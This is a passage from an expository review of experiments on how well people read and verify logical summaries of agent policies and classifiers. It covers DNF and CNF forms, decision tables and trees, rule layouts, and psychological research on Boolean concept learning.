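The addition helps a computer count states, but a human reader learns only that there is or isn't a vehicle to the right.

The pilots suggest that form can matter a great deal when it makes a rule long enough. Participants mostly refused to read the long versions rather than misreading them. The main experiment dropped these forms, so it compared only forms that people were willing to read, and its results on formula size cover only the remaining lengths.

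### What affected accuracy, time and confidence

Participants answered 92.6% of the questions correctly. On average, they took 32.5 seconds per question and rated their confidence 4.56 out of 5. Booth and colleagues built a statistical model for each of these measures to find out what influenced it. The models accounted for some participants being generally faster, more accurate or more confident than others. The researchers described each formula by its size and logical properties instead of by the name of its form, and tested whether removing a factor made the model fit worse. The p-values below give the probability of a result at least this strong if the factor had no effect. The researchers counted p-values below 0.05 as significant.

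| Factor | Accuracy | Time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Formula size | 0.946 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Inverted form | 0.046 | 0.806 | 0.532 |
| CNF structure | 0.836 | 0.695 | 0.424 |
| DNF structure | 0.594 | 0.739 | 0.472 |
| "Or" branches exclude one another | 0.502 | 0.698 | 0.513 |
| "And" branches share no predicates (decomposability) | 0.996 | 0.176 | 0.040 |
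| Every "or" is a decision on one predicate | 0.347 | 0.025 | 0.404 |

Domain had by far the clearest effect. Booth and colleagues had expected it to affect only time, since the same formula can appear in any domain, but it also affected accuracy and confidence. Participants also rated their workload from 0 to 100 after each domain, and chopsticks scored 40, compared with 35 for triage and 34 for driving. In the interviews, 17 of the 25 participants called chopsticks the hardest domain. Some blamed the arithmetic, some had trouble keeping track of left and right, and one said it came last and they were tired.

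This probably reflects the effort of deciding which predicates are true. A driver can see at a glance whether there is a car to the left, but "my right hand outs my opponent's left" takes a small calculation, and a triage rule may require checking whether a pulse is between 40 and 70. If people spent much of the 32.5 seconds on such judgments, a difference of a few seconds between two logical forms would be hard to detect. A summary's author may then help readers more by choosing predicates they can easily judge than by rearranging the connectives.

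Formula size, measured as the number of nodes in a network drawing of the formula, affected time and confidence but not accuracy. Presumably, people took longer over larger formulas and felt less sure, but were right just as often. This suggests that readers of short rules can make up for some extra length by taking more time, though an inspector with hundreds of rules to check may not have that time.

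The conference's online text lists eight degrees of freedom for formula size, roughly the number of separate quantities that the test estimates. But the p-values fit one degree of freedom, as one would expect if the model treats size as a single number. The difference matters for the effect of size on confidence, because eight degrees of freedom would raise the p-value to about 0.046, making the effect as weak as those of the logical properties. The p-value of 0.404 for the effect of decision structure on confidence also doesn't match its test statistic of 0.070. A statistic of 0.70 would match, so this looks like a misplaced decimal point. The result isn't significant with either number.

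Neither DNF structure nor CNF structure had a significant effect on any measure. Three of the other properties each had one significant effect: inverted forms affected accuracy, decision structure increased response time, and decomposability increased confidence.

The slower responses to decision structure are plausible. In a drawn diagram, someone who knows there is no car to the left follows one line and ignores the rest. In an indented list, the same test appears as an "or" with two branches, and the reader has to look at both to discover that one doesn't apply. When two branches lead to the same place, an indented list also has to print the shared part twice or refer back to it.

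The confidence result is harder to interpret because an ordinary DNF can also be decomposable. Booth and colleagues associate decomposability with d-DNNF and decision diagrams, but their definition requires only that the branches of an "and" share no predicates. Any DNF meets it if no term repeats a predicate. If the analysis counted DNFs as decomposable, the result has little to do with compiled forms.

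### "None of"

The interviews provide the clearest evidence that wording matters. When Booth and colleagues asked which connectives, if any, were hard, 23 of the 25 participants named "none of". Only one explicitly mentioned "not both of". So many participants named "none of" that the interviewers stopped listing it as an option, and people still brought it up.

Booth and colleagues had expected "none of" to be harmless and "not both of" to cause trouble, because English has the word "nor" but no everyday word for "not both". The results were the opposite. Participants said that "none of" made them "flip the logic". One said it was especially hard to track because they were usually looking for true statements. In most of the other lists, a true statement counts towards the group being true, but under "none of" a single true statement makes the group false.

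Ten participants also found double negatives difficult. One, looking at an example with two negated connectives, said, "Yikes, I hate negatives!" The psychologists Chase and Clark had shown decades earlier that people take longer to judge even a single statement when it is negated.

The accuracy result supports the same conclusion, but less strongly than it seems to. The inverted forms included both "none of" and "not both of", so the statistical test can't show which of the two caused errors. An inverted form also needn't contain either. For example, the merging rule's DNF already counts as inverted because exactly half of the literals in each of its two terms are negated. If many formulas were like this, the measured effect would understate the harm done by "none of". Booth and colleagues advise avoiding negated groups wherever possible.

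Booth and colleagues also showed participants a DNF, a CNF, an inverted formula and a d-DNNF with four levels of nesting. Most called either the DNF or the CNF the easiest. One participant said the d-DNNF would be "not too hard" but might take longer because of the nesting, and another called it "tedious but easy to follow". Many pointed out that a DNF let them stop early, and that a d-DNNF sometimes required even less work.

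The work needed to check a policy summary depends on the state as well as the form, so averaging over states can hide differences between forms. In the merging rule, for example, if there is a vehicle to the left, a reader of the nested list can stop at the first statement, while a reader of the DNF has to reject two terms. If the left lane is free and there is a vehicle in front, the reader can stop after two statements in either list.

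### How much the result can tell us

Booth and colleagues conclude that translating a rule into DNF or CNF before showing it to someone may be unnecessary. They also write that a form's computational tractability, meaning how many questions a computer can answer quickly from it, seems neither to help nor to hinder people. The evidence for the first conclusion is reasonable for short rules and single-case checks, but it doesn't show that the forms are equally easy.

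The 25 participants gave 1,500 answers, and 92.6% were correct. With only about 111 wrong answers, there was little room for one form to do better than another. DNF accounted for 225 of the answers and CNF for 150. If all answers are treated as independent, the margin of error for the difference between these two forms is roughly five percentage points. The experiment would therefore probably have missed a considerable practical difference, such as readers making mistakes on 5% of DNFs and 9% of CNFs. To show that two forms are equivalent, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference they could ignore, then collect enough answers to rule out anything larger.

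The few positive results are also uncertain. The table contains 24 tests, so the strict Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below about 0.002. The effects of domain and size meet this threshold, if the printed p-values are right, but the p-values for the three effects of logical properties are well above it. These three effects also fail a more lenient correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries. If none of the logical properties had any effect and the 18 tests of them were independent, about one would be significant by chance, and three or more would be significant about 6% of the time. The interviews also support the effect of "none of", but these p-values are the only evidence for the effects of decision structure on time and decomposability on confidence.

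Another reason for caution is that the models accounted for differences between participants but not between individual questions. If the few decision diagrams in the experiment happened to have awkward scenarios, the influence of those scenarios could appear as an effect of decision structure.

The models also adjusted for formula size when testing the other properties, which is the right way to find out whether a form is hard to read for reasons other than its length. But converting a DNF into a CNF can change the length along with the form. If the conversion triples the length, the reader will probably need more time, even though the analysis would count this as an effect of size. So although no difference between CNF and DNF showed up after adjusting for size, the choice between them may still affect readers.

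The conclusion about tractability has a different problem, because the forms differ in which questions about all states a computer can answer easily, but participants only applied a rule to one state at a time. Booth and colleagues' ranking of the forms by how many questions they make easy is also doubtful in one place. It puts exclusive DNF no higher than ordinary DNF, and below d-DNNF. But exclusive DNF is a special case of both, so every question that is easy for either is also easy for exclusive DNF.

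The experiment included bad agents to make guessing unreliable, not to test fault-finding. If every agent drove sensibly, someone who knows how to drive could often guess what it would do without reading its rule.

It seems to have worked, at least in part. An average of 92.6% is about 55.6 correct answers out of 60. Even if participants got all 48 questions about good agents right, they also got about 63% of the 12 questions about bad agents right, which isn't far above the 50% that guessing would produce. The real figure is probably higher, since people surely made some mistakes with the good agents too. Separate scores for the bad agents would have better measured how well people read.

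Participants predicted what an agent would do, but nobody asked them whether anything was wrong with it. Suppose they see the faulty driver's rule, (L ∧ ¬E) ∨ ¬F, and a scenario in which there is a car to the left and the exit isn't next. The correct answer is that the driver merges left, which means steering into the other car. Participants who give this answer score a point whether or not they notice the problem.

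Booth and colleagues acknowledge that the study's size and participants limit what it can show. They also describe text as a baseline and leave other formats for later work. Drawings might well have changed the results for decision diagrams. In related research on logical proofs, Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) report that people in their earlier studies preferred tree-shaped proofs to written ones, and shorter proofs to longer ones. These preferences were stronger in people with more aptitude for logical reasoning. But these findings are about which proofs people prefer, so they don't directly show which policy summaries people can verify accurately.

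### Later studies

No direct replication seems to exist as of late 2026, although one would be fairly easy to run because Booth and colleagues posted their code, all the questions, a script for running the study and the follow-up discussion in a public repository, *Logic Interpretability* (2019). Theorists continue to use size as a stand-in for readability. Cooper and colleagues, for example, assume that a classifier is interpretable if each of its decisions has an explanation small enough for a person to understand easily.

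The closest follow-up is *Evaluating the Interpretability of Threshold Operators* by Righetti, Porello and Confalonieri (2022). They tested 58 students, 33 with a background in computer science and 25 in philosophy. They were mainly interested in rules written as point scores. For example, a bank might give an applicant 2 points for being rich and 1 for being married, subtract 1 for having children, and grant a loan if the total is at least 1. The same rule in DNF is (¬Parent ∧ Married) ∨ Rich.

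They compared such scores with three kinds of DNF: a short one, one with exclusive terms, and the full list of models that Booth and colleagues had dropped. They used abstract letters and logical symbols instead of English sentences, as in the rule (¬A ∧ C) ∨ B, to keep participants from relying on prior knowledge of a subject.

Unlike Booth and colleagues, they used two tasks. In the classification task, participants applied a rule to one case, such as one where A and C are false and B is true. In the inspection task, they judged whether a condition was necessary, for instance whether something must have B to satisfy the rule. This is a property check, since participants had to determine whether the rule is ever true without B. In this example, ¬A ∧ C is enough to satisfy the rule, so B isn't necessary.

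Accuracy with the DNFs was 91% for classification and 87% for inspection. Righetti and colleagues also give results for each kind of DNF. Although they don't label these by task, the averages match those of the inspection task:

| Form | Correct | Average time | Confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short DNF | 91% | 21.0 s | 6.2 |
| DNF with exclusive terms | 90% | 25.0 s | 5.7 |
| Full list of models | 78% | 40.0 s | 5.2 |
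| Point score | 83% | 19.8 s | 5.8 |

People took almost twice as long with the full list as with the short DNF and made more than twice as many errors. A computer can easily answer this kind of question from any DNF, but the full list gives people more terms to check. One of the example rules has 4 terms and 8 literals in the short DNF, compared with 9 terms and 36 literals in the full list. If the questions were divided evenly, each kind of DNF received about 116 answers, so the 13-point gap in error rates is unlikely to be chance.

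Booth and colleagues found no effect of size on accuracy, but differences between the two studies could explain this apparent contradiction. A reader applying a DNF to a single case can often stop early, but one who wants to confirm that B is necessary has to check every term and may overlook one that lacks it. Righetti and colleagues also included the form that participants in the earlier pilots wouldn't read, and they used symbols where Booth and colleagues used English. Only an experiment that varies both length and task could tell these explanations apart.

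The point scores show that the shortest version of a rule isn't necessarily the easiest to check. People checked them about as fast as the short DNFs, but with 83% accuracy rather than 91%. To find out from the loan score whether being rich is necessary, a reader has to work out the highest total someone could reach without it. That total is 1, for someone married with no children, which is just enough for a loan. In the DNF, the reader only has to notice a term that doesn't mention being rich. But the evidence for this difference is weak, because Righetti and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between scores and DNFs overall.

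Familiarity affected how confident people were with the two notations. The computer science students, who had learned about DNFs in their courses, were more confident with DNFs than with scores. The philosophy students had studied neither and were more confident with scores. Participants in the 2019 study also rated themselves as fairly familiar with logic, so a less experienced group might have found some of the forms harder.

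No participant in the inspection task saw a CNF, and all the questions were about what is necessary rather than what is sufficient, so the results don't test the prediction that DNF suits prohibitions and CNF suits obligations.

In *On Interpretability and Overreliance* (2024), Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun compared decisions people made with an opaque model and with interpretable ones, taking into account what people believed beforehand. They found that interpretable models can lead people to rely on them more than the available information justifies, and that the degree of overreliance varies between models that seem equally interpretable.

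The same three researchers also compared two versions of one model, one written as a DNF and one as a score, in *What do we even know about interpretability?* People relied more on the score but made more serious errors with it. When the researchers gave the score non-integer coefficients, which made it seem more complex, people behaved much as they did with the DNF.

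## Experiments with decision tables, decision trees and written rules

Booth and colleagues printed every form as an indented list, so nobody in their experiment read a table or a drawn tree. Other researchers have compared those formats, often using models for business decisions such as lending. They disagree about which format people read best, partly because they use "decision table" to mean two different things.

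### Tables against trees

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary decision trees, propositional rules and oblique rules on credit-scoring problems, in which a model sorts loan applicants into good and bad risks. A propositional rule joins simple conditions, as in "if income is low and the loan is large, refuse". An oblique rule compares a weighted sum of several features with a threshold, as in "refuse if debt minus half the income is above 10". People were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with the other three formats, and tables clearly won when they voted afterwards on ease of use.

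Huysmans and colleagues tested business students who had never used decision tables, decision trees or written rules, according to *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016). The students answered three kinds of question. One asked them to classify an applicant, which is a single-case check. The other two were property checks, in which they decided whether a model agreed with a statement and whether two models were equivalent. Deciding equivalence is hard even for a computer when the rules are in CNF or DNF.

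In a summary of the results, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* that the logical questions were considerably harder than classifying. Larger models made people slower, less accurate and less confident. The results gave only limited support to "cognitive fit", the idea that people do best when the format suits the type of question. This is some evidence against the prediction that DNF suits questions about prohibitions and CNF suits questions about obligations, but it doesn't refute that prediction, because the experiment didn't compare those two forms or those two kinds of question.

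Other studies favour trees. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) showed students pairs of models from three tree-learning and three rule-learning programs and asked which in each pair was easier to understand. The students found trees more understandable than rules. (Piltaver and colleagues report that there were 50 students, but *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) reports 100.) This doesn't contradict the result for tables, because the students saw no tables and gave opinions instead of solving problems.

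The real conflict is with two older studies. Subramanian, Nosek and colleagues (1992), in *A Comparison of the Decision Table and Tree*, compared the two formats because systems analysts use both to explain conditional logic to programmers and to validate it with the future user. Trees came out ahead. So they did in a larger experiment by Vizjak Pavšič, Musek and Rajkovič (1995), in *Razumljivost baz znanja kot dejavnik učinkovitosti ekspertnih sistemov za podporo odločanju*, a Slovene study of a program that helps experts make decisions. They gave 266 students and secondary-school pupils the same multiple-choice questions about the same ten concepts, such as how to rate a product or allocate a housing loan. Each person saw only one format. The researchers scored comprehension as

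(correct answers − wrong answers) / (correct answers + wrong answers)

so a score of 1 means that every answer was correct and 0 means that half were.

| Format | Readers | Score | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 73 | 0.55 | 77.5% |
| Table of rules | 65 | 0.32 | 66% |
| Three-dimensional graph | 68 | 0.26 | 63% |
| Weights for each criterion | 60 | −0.07 | 46.5% |

The weights carry less information than the other formats, so their low score is partly unavoidable. Trees were the only format that didn't become noticeably harder when a concept depended on three criteria instead of two.

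It matters what these tables looked like. The example in the Slovene paper rates a product's market prospects:

| Price competitiveness | Quality | Market rating |
|---|---|---|
| above average | average or better | above average |
| average or better | above average | above average |
| average | average | average |
| below average | any | below average |
| any | below average | below average |

A product that is above average on both criteria fits the first two rows, and one that is below average on both fits the last two. The overlapping rows happen to agree, but a reader who has found one matching row can't be sure of that without reading the others. According to *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Huysmans and colleagues used single-hit tables, in which every case fits exactly one row. In *Extracting Complete and Consistent Knowledge Patterns from Data*,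 Wets, Vanthienen and colleagues consider this difference so important that they don't count tables with overlapping cases as real decision tables.

A single-hit table can also have the same logical form as a tree. When the merging table from the highway example is reduced to a single-hit table that tests L first, then F, then R, four rows remain: car to the left; no car to the left but one in front; no car to the left or in front but one to the right; no car on any side. These rows match the four paths of the tree that tests the predicates in that order. When a table and a tree match in this way, any difference in how well people read them comes from the layout.

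Overlap is therefore a plausible reason why tables did worse than the alternatives in 1995 and better in 2011. Differences between the participants explain less, since both experiments tested mostly young people without special training in the formats. The tasks also differed, as Huysmans and colleagues asked about whole models, while the Slovene concepts had only two or three criteria each. An experiment that gave comparable readers a tree, a single-hit table and an overlapping table of the same rule could distinguish between these explanations.

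Asking people which form they prefer is a poor substitute for testing their understanding, because preferences vary with profession even when understanding hardly does. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) compared four ways of writing rules for loan and fraud decisions: a formula that multiplies features together, a "directional" rule and two kinds of point score. With every form, participants correctly answered 92–100% of questions about the effect of a given condition. But finance and risk professionals chose the directional rule in 57% of their assessments and a point score in 29%, while AI researchers chose the directional rule in 18% and a point score in 72%.

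### One path or the whole tree

In their 2016 study, Piltaver and colleagues looked at what makes one tree harder to read than another. They used trees that sort animals into classes such as mammal, bird and amphibian by features such as feathers, fins and number of legs. The trees had between 3 and 11 leaves, the end points that give the answer. Of the 69 respondents, who were data-mining researchers, other computing specialists and students, 52 completed all 98 questions. Four of the tasks had correct answers:

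| Task | What respondents did | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the class of a given animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Validate | Decide whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Explain | Say which features must change, stay the same or don't matter for the animal to move to another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Discover | Find a property that is unusual for a class | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

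In the validation task, respondents checked whether the tree had a given property. One question asked whether, according to the tree, amphibians have a backbone and don't breathe. Respondents did almost as well on these questions as on questions about single cases, and took slightly less time. Huysmans and colleagues, by contrast, had found logical questions much harder.

One likely reason is the number of possible answers. With seven classes and at most 11 leaves, each class must usually have had few leaves, so respondents could find the amphibians and trace one or two paths back. A credit model has only two answers, so "refuse" may appear at many leaves, and checking a statement about refused applicants means checking the path to each one. The rules for an agent with five actions could resemble either case, depending on how often each action appears in the tree.

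Another possible reason is that respondents already knew the answers. Piltaver and colleagues chose a subject that everyone knew, so that no respondent would have an advantage. But someone who knows that frogs breathe may reject the statement about amphibians without consulting the tree, and so might not notice if the tree were wrong.

The best predictor of difficulty was question depth, the number of steps to the deepest leaf a reader needs to answer the question. When Piltaver and colleagues increased it while keeping the number of leaves and branches per test the same, respondents took significantly longer to classify examples in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated the questions significantly harder in 16. Accuracy didn't change in the classification task. In the other tasks it tended to fall with depth, but not significantly.

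The number of leaves mattered less than question depth, particularly when people classified an animal or explained its classification. The difference was smaller for validation and discovery, which require reading more of the tree. This fits Kohler and colleagues' distinction between reproducing one decision and reading a whole policy.

When people rated the difficulty of 11 whole trees, the average rating correlated more strongly with the number of leaves (0.97) than with the depth of the tree (0.57). About as many respondents preferred a deeper tree with two-way splits as preferred a shallower one with three-way splits.

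However, larger models don't always get worse ratings. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) points out that Allahyari and Lavesson's students preferred smaller models on one data set and larger ones on another. It also cites a 1993 report by Kononenko, in which medical experts rejected learned rules because they were too short. According to the paper, these judgements draw on what people know about the subject, whereas most evidence for short models concerns how easy they are to read. A doctor who notices that a rule omits a familiar symptom may have a good reason to reject it, but this kind of validation is possible only because the doctor knows the subject.

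Expertise mattered most for the less routine tasks. Data-mining experts found the unusual property 89% of the time, compared with 64% for students. Experts also did better at the explanation task (96% versus 83%), but the two groups did equally well at validation. A study that tests only students may therefore underestimate how well experts do at some tasks but not others.

People were slower and less accurate when they had to check a negated statement. This difference in wording had the largest effect of any factor, ahead of question depth, the number of leaves and the number of branches.

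### The same rules in a different layout

Piltaver and colleagues also showed respondents pairs of trees with the same content in different styles and asked which was easier to understand, on a scale from −3 to 3. Respondents rated drawn trees easier than plain-text versions by an average of 2.31 points, the biggest difference in any of these comparisons. They rated trees with meaningful feature and class names easier than trees with meaningless ones by 1.54 points, and trees with the shallower branches on the left easier than trees with branches in random order by 0.56.

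These are opinions, and respondents may have favoured the winning style because they had already used it for dozens of questions. Still, the first result suggests that drawings might have helped readers of the decision diagrams in the 2019 experiment.

The evidence that layout affects performance is better for written rules. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets*, recruited 338 people online and analysed the results of 303. Everyone read the same 18 rules in the same order. The rules predicted the risk of a disease from eight features, and each had up to three conditions. The researchers named the features after minerals because people in a pilot study had answered from intuition when the features were ones such as age and weight.

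One group read the rules as ordinary lines of text. The other three groups saw them in aligned columns, one for each feature, with the conditions shown as text, as coloured graphics or as both. The merging rule's DNF looks like this in aligned form:

| Situation | Car to the left | Car in front | Car to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | – |
| 2 | no | – | yes |

The table is the same DNF with two overlapping terms, and only the position of the literals has changed. An inspector can check whether the car ever merges into an occupied lane by reading down the first column, whereas in a line of text the relevant literal could be anywhere in each term.

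Participants answered two kinds of question. In the first, they were given a condition, such as a high calcium level, and had to find the most common prediction among the rules that matched it. In the second, they were given a prediction and had to find the most common value of a feature among the rules with that prediction. Participants took just over 40 seconds per question of the first kind with text in lines, and 18 to 19 seconds less with each of the three aligned layouts. For the second kind, alignment saved 7 seconds with text, 11 with graphics and 10 with both. Accuracy was high and stayed within three percentage points of that for text in lines.

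Changing the layout therefore cut the time by up to almost half without changing the logic. Booth and colleagues found that neither CNF nor DNF structure had a significant effect on response time. The tasks were different, though, and alignment should help most when a reader has to search all the rules for one feature, and less when they apply a single rule to a single case.

The questions also don't test whether readers can check a property of the policy. They ask for the most common answer among the rules, but one rule may cover far more cases than another. A single rule is also enough to break a prohibition, and a reader could get the majority right and still miss that rule. The study had no group that saw graphics in unaligned rules, so it can't show the effect of graphics alone. Yuan and colleagues warn that the aligned layouts need more space.

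*RuleMatrix* (2018) used a similar layout to explain an opaque model, a small neural network that predicted diabetes. It displayed 20 rules extracted from the network in an interactive grid. Participants completed 12 tasks, averaging about 74 seconds per task, and were right most of the time. They slowed down when they had to compare several rules and several features. One participant liked being able to "locate my hypotheses in the rules", which is a reasonable description of validation because the grid helped him find the relevant rules, but he had to supply the hypotheses. The experiment tested whether people could use the grid but did not compare it with a list.

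### Empty and clashing cells

Tables have another advantage for error detection, which only single-hit tables fully offer. Suppose someone summarises the highway driver with three rules:

- If the left lane is free and there is a car in front, merge left.
- If there is a car in front and my exit is next, slow down.
- If there is no car in front, speed up.

They look sensible. To turn them into a single-hit table, we list the possible cases and fill in whatever the rules recommend:

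| Car in front | Car to the left | Exit next | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | – | – | speed up |
| yes | no | no | merge left |
| yes | no | yes | merge left / slow down |
| yes | yes | yes | slow down |
| yes | yes | no | |

The third row has two actions because the first two rules contradict each other when the left lane is free and the exit is next. The last row has no action because no rule covers the case where there is a car in front, another to the left, and the exit isn't next.

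In the written list, a reader has to search for both contradictions and gaps. A contradiction involves two rules, so the reader can check whether each pair of rules could apply at once. The number of pairs grows from three for three rules to 190 for 20 rules. Gaps are harder to find because the reader needs a case in which no rule applies, and deciding whether such a case exists is the satisfiability problem again. In the table, someone has already gone through all the cases, so both errors are visible in the last column. Wets and colleagues argue that only single-hit tables make these checks easy, because a reader who finds a case in one place knows that it occurs nowhere else.

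One experiment on writing rules gives this argument only partial support. Halverson (1993), in *An empirical investigation comparing IF-THEN rules and decision tables*, followed 30 undergraduates for eight weeks as they learned to program rule-based systems. After four weeks, their tables covered cases significantly more consistently than their IF-THEN rules did. But after eight weeks, their IF-THEN rules were significantly more complete and more correct than their tables. This is surprising, since tables ought to help most with completeness. The students still preferred tables and thought them easier.

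Halverson's students wrote the tables themselves, so they could make mistakes in listing the cases. When a computer builds the table from existing rules, it can list every case without error, and the person only has to read the result. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against using tables to check rules.

A table with no gaps or contradictions can still be wrong. In the example, the driver speeds up whenever the road ahead is empty, even if its exit is next. That row has exactly one action, so nothing in its form shows the reader that it is wrong. Wets and colleagues likewise say that when rules are learned from data, an expert still has to approve each entry, including the unambiguous ones.

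Software that turns rules into a table can also hide their gaps and contradictions. Wets and colleagues describe two ways of converting learned rules. One shows the gaps and contradictions and leaves the expert to resolve them. The other, which they tested, puts the rules in order, uses the first one that matches, and fills any remaining gaps with a default answer. The reader then can't tell which entries came from a rule that fitted the data and which came from the default.

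A learned agent takes some action in every state, even if the action is to do nothing, so an empty cell in a decision table reveals a gap in the summary. Filling the cell with a default action hides the gap and may misstate what the agent does there. A cell with two actions may mean that the agent acts differently in states that the predicates don't distinguish. If the software keeps only the first action, the reader can't see this sign that the predicates are too coarse.

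A full table over n predicates is long because it lists every case, which takes 2ⁿ rows. Combining rows shortens the table a great deal for some rules. Wets and colleagues reduce an example from nine cases to five without changing its meaning. The full table for the robot with ten joints shrinks from over a million rows to 2,047 if we combine rows along the paths of a tree that tests each joint's sensors together. But the table for the hallway light has no rows that can be combined. In *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004) used decision diagrams as a more concise way to show extracted credit rules.

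Wets and colleagues kept their tables small by selecting the relevant features before learning any rules. Readers can check these tables for gaps and contradictions only with respect to the selected features.

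## Psychological experiments on and, or and not

Psychologists have studied which combinations of "and", "or" and "not" people find difficult. In most of their experiments, people saw objects that did or didn't belong to a category and had to work out the rule for membership, such as "red and square". Psychologists call such a rule a Boolean concept. The results give some reasons why people might find one logical form easier than another, although learning a rule from examples is a different task from reading one.

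### The length of the shortest formula

People learn "red and square" more easily than "red or square", a finding that goes back to a 1956 book by Bruner, Goodnow and Austin. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird review this research in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (2013) and describe a larger experiment from 1961 by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins. Its objects had three yes-or-no features, which gives eight possible objects, and each concept fit exactly four of them. There are six types of such concepts, if we ignore which feature plays which role. The easiest type depends on a single feature. The hardest works like a hallway light with three switches, because changing any one feature changes whether the object fits the concept. The order of difficulty was the same whether people guessed at one object after another or saw all eight sorted from the start.

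Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed a simple explanation. He defined a concept's Boolean complexity as the number of literals in the shortest equivalent formula, using only "and", "or" and "not". To find it, we can list the objects that fit the concept and then shorten the list. For the easiest type, the list might be

(¬A ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C) ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬B ∧ C) ∨ (¬A ∧ B ∧ ¬C) ∨ (¬A ∧ B ∧ C)

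This formula has 12 literals, but B and C occur in every possible combination, so they make no difference. The formula simplifies to ¬A, so its complexity is 1.

The hardest type also starts with 12 literals. It fits the objects that have none or two of the three features. As with the hallway light, we can't drop any of them, and the best we can do is to take out A:

(A ∧ ((B ∧ ¬C) ∨ (¬B ∧ C))) ∨ (¬A ∧ ((B ∧ C) ∨ (¬B ∧ ¬C)))

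That leaves 10 literals.

Feldman tested the idea on 41 types of concept with three or four features. He showed people drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. Participants studied a screen with all the examples and non-examples of a "species" for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified every possible amoeba from memory. Their accuracy fell as the concept's Boolean complexity rose.

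People also did better when the smaller group of amoebas was labeled "examples". Feldman uses this to explain why "and" is easier than "or". Both rules have two literals, and each separates one of the four combinations of two features from the other three. That single combination is the example for "and" but the non-example for "or".

Formula length and this labelling effect together explained about 50% of the variation in accuracy. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird point out that the labelling effect accounts for almost 20 percentage points of this, which leaves about 30 for length. They also report that some of Feldman's formulas weren't the shortest possible. The correct lengths predict difficulty much less well.

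### The number of possibilities

In Goodwin and Johnson-Laird's rival theory, people picture the separate possibilities that fit a concept and merge any two that differ only in an irrelevant feature. Each remaining possibility is a mental model, and a concept with more models is harder to learn.

The highway driver's merging rule holds in three states, all with the left lane free: cars in front and to the right, a car only in front, and a car only to the right. The first two differ only in whether there is a car to the right, so they merge into "left lane free, car in front". The other model is "left lane free, no car in front, car to the right". These are the two terms of the exclusive DNF:

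(¬L ∧ F) ∨ (¬L ∧ ¬F ∧ R)

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird note the resemblance between mental models and DNF. Their measure is roughly the number of terms in a DNF, while Feldman's is the number of literals in the shortest formula of any form. For the merging rule, the shortest formula is the CNF ¬L ∧ (F ∨ R), which has three literals.

The accounts agree on some of the six types from 1961 and differ on others. The two middle columns give the lengths Feldman used and the corrected lengths.

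| Type | Rule | Literals (Feldman) | Literals (corrected) | Mental models | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | A is absent | 1 | 1 | 1 | easiest |
| II | A and B are both present or both absent | 4 | 4 | 2 | second |
| III | If C is present, B is absent; otherwise A is absent | 6 | 4 | 2 | middle |
| IV | At most one of A, B and C is present | 6 | 5 | 3 | middle |
| V | A is present exactly when B and C both are | 6 | 6 | 3 | middle |
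| VI | None or two of A, B and C are present | 10 | 10 | 4 | hardest |

Types IV and V are a useful comparison because each fits four objects out of eight, so the labelling effect can't favour either. Type V should be harder according to the corrected lengths, but the two should be equally hard according to the number of models, and in the experiment they were about equally hard. However, both measures rank types II and III as equally hard, although people find type III harder. Only Feldman's uncorrected lengths match the whole order, and it is hard to see why a formula's length should matter when a shorter equivalent exists.

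On Feldman's own data, the number of models explains 57% of the variation in difficulty, slightly more than length and labelling combined. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird are reviewing their own theory, but they concede that it is incomplete. A later measure of Feldman's, which breaks a concept down into simpler formulas, explains some of the variation that the number of models does not.

The two accounts differ much more on longer rules. Consider a robot with ten joints and two sensors on each joint. The rule that it moves when every joint has at least one working sensor takes 20 literals, and so does the rule that it moves when all 20 sensors work. The first rule has at least 1,024 models, because every DNF for it has at least that many terms, while the second has only one. Feldman's amoebas had at most four features, too few to produce a gap this large.

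Neither measure directly determines which form to print. All equivalent forms of a rule have the same shortest formula and the same possibilities, so each theory gives the rule's CNF and DNF the same score. To predict how the forms will differ for readers, we have to assume something about how people process what they read. A DNF saves readers work if they turn whatever they read into a list of possibilities, but they may never need that list if they test one requirement after another.

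In another experiment by Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, participants worked out how three switches controlled a light and then described the rule. Most descriptions were lists of alternatives joined by "or", which is some evidence in favour of DNF, and only 2% were minimal formulas. Many weren't Boolean, such as those that counted switches or said that two were in the same position. One rule that every theory predicts to be difficult was easy, because people could describe the switches as "all on or all off".

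The comparison of CNF, DNF and the other forms leaves out summaries that may also use words for counting and sameness. These can be shorter than summaries restricted to "and", "or" and "not". For example, the rule for the ten-switch hallway light is very long in both DNF and CNF, but one short sentence containing "an odd number" states it completely.

### Comparing whole languages

Feldman's measure depends on which connectives a formula may use. "Exactly one of A and B" takes four literals with "and", "or" and "not", but only two if the language has a word for "one or the other but not both". If people think in an internal language, they should find a concept easier when it is shorter to express in that language. *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016) used this idea to compare candidate languages, including one restricted to CNF and one restricted to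 DNF.

An online experiment tested 1,596 people on 108 concepts, some of which went beyond Boolean logic. Participants had to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language, from up to 25 sets of one to five objects, which varied in shape, colour and size. For each set, they said which objects were wudsy and then saw the right answers, which stayed on the screen.

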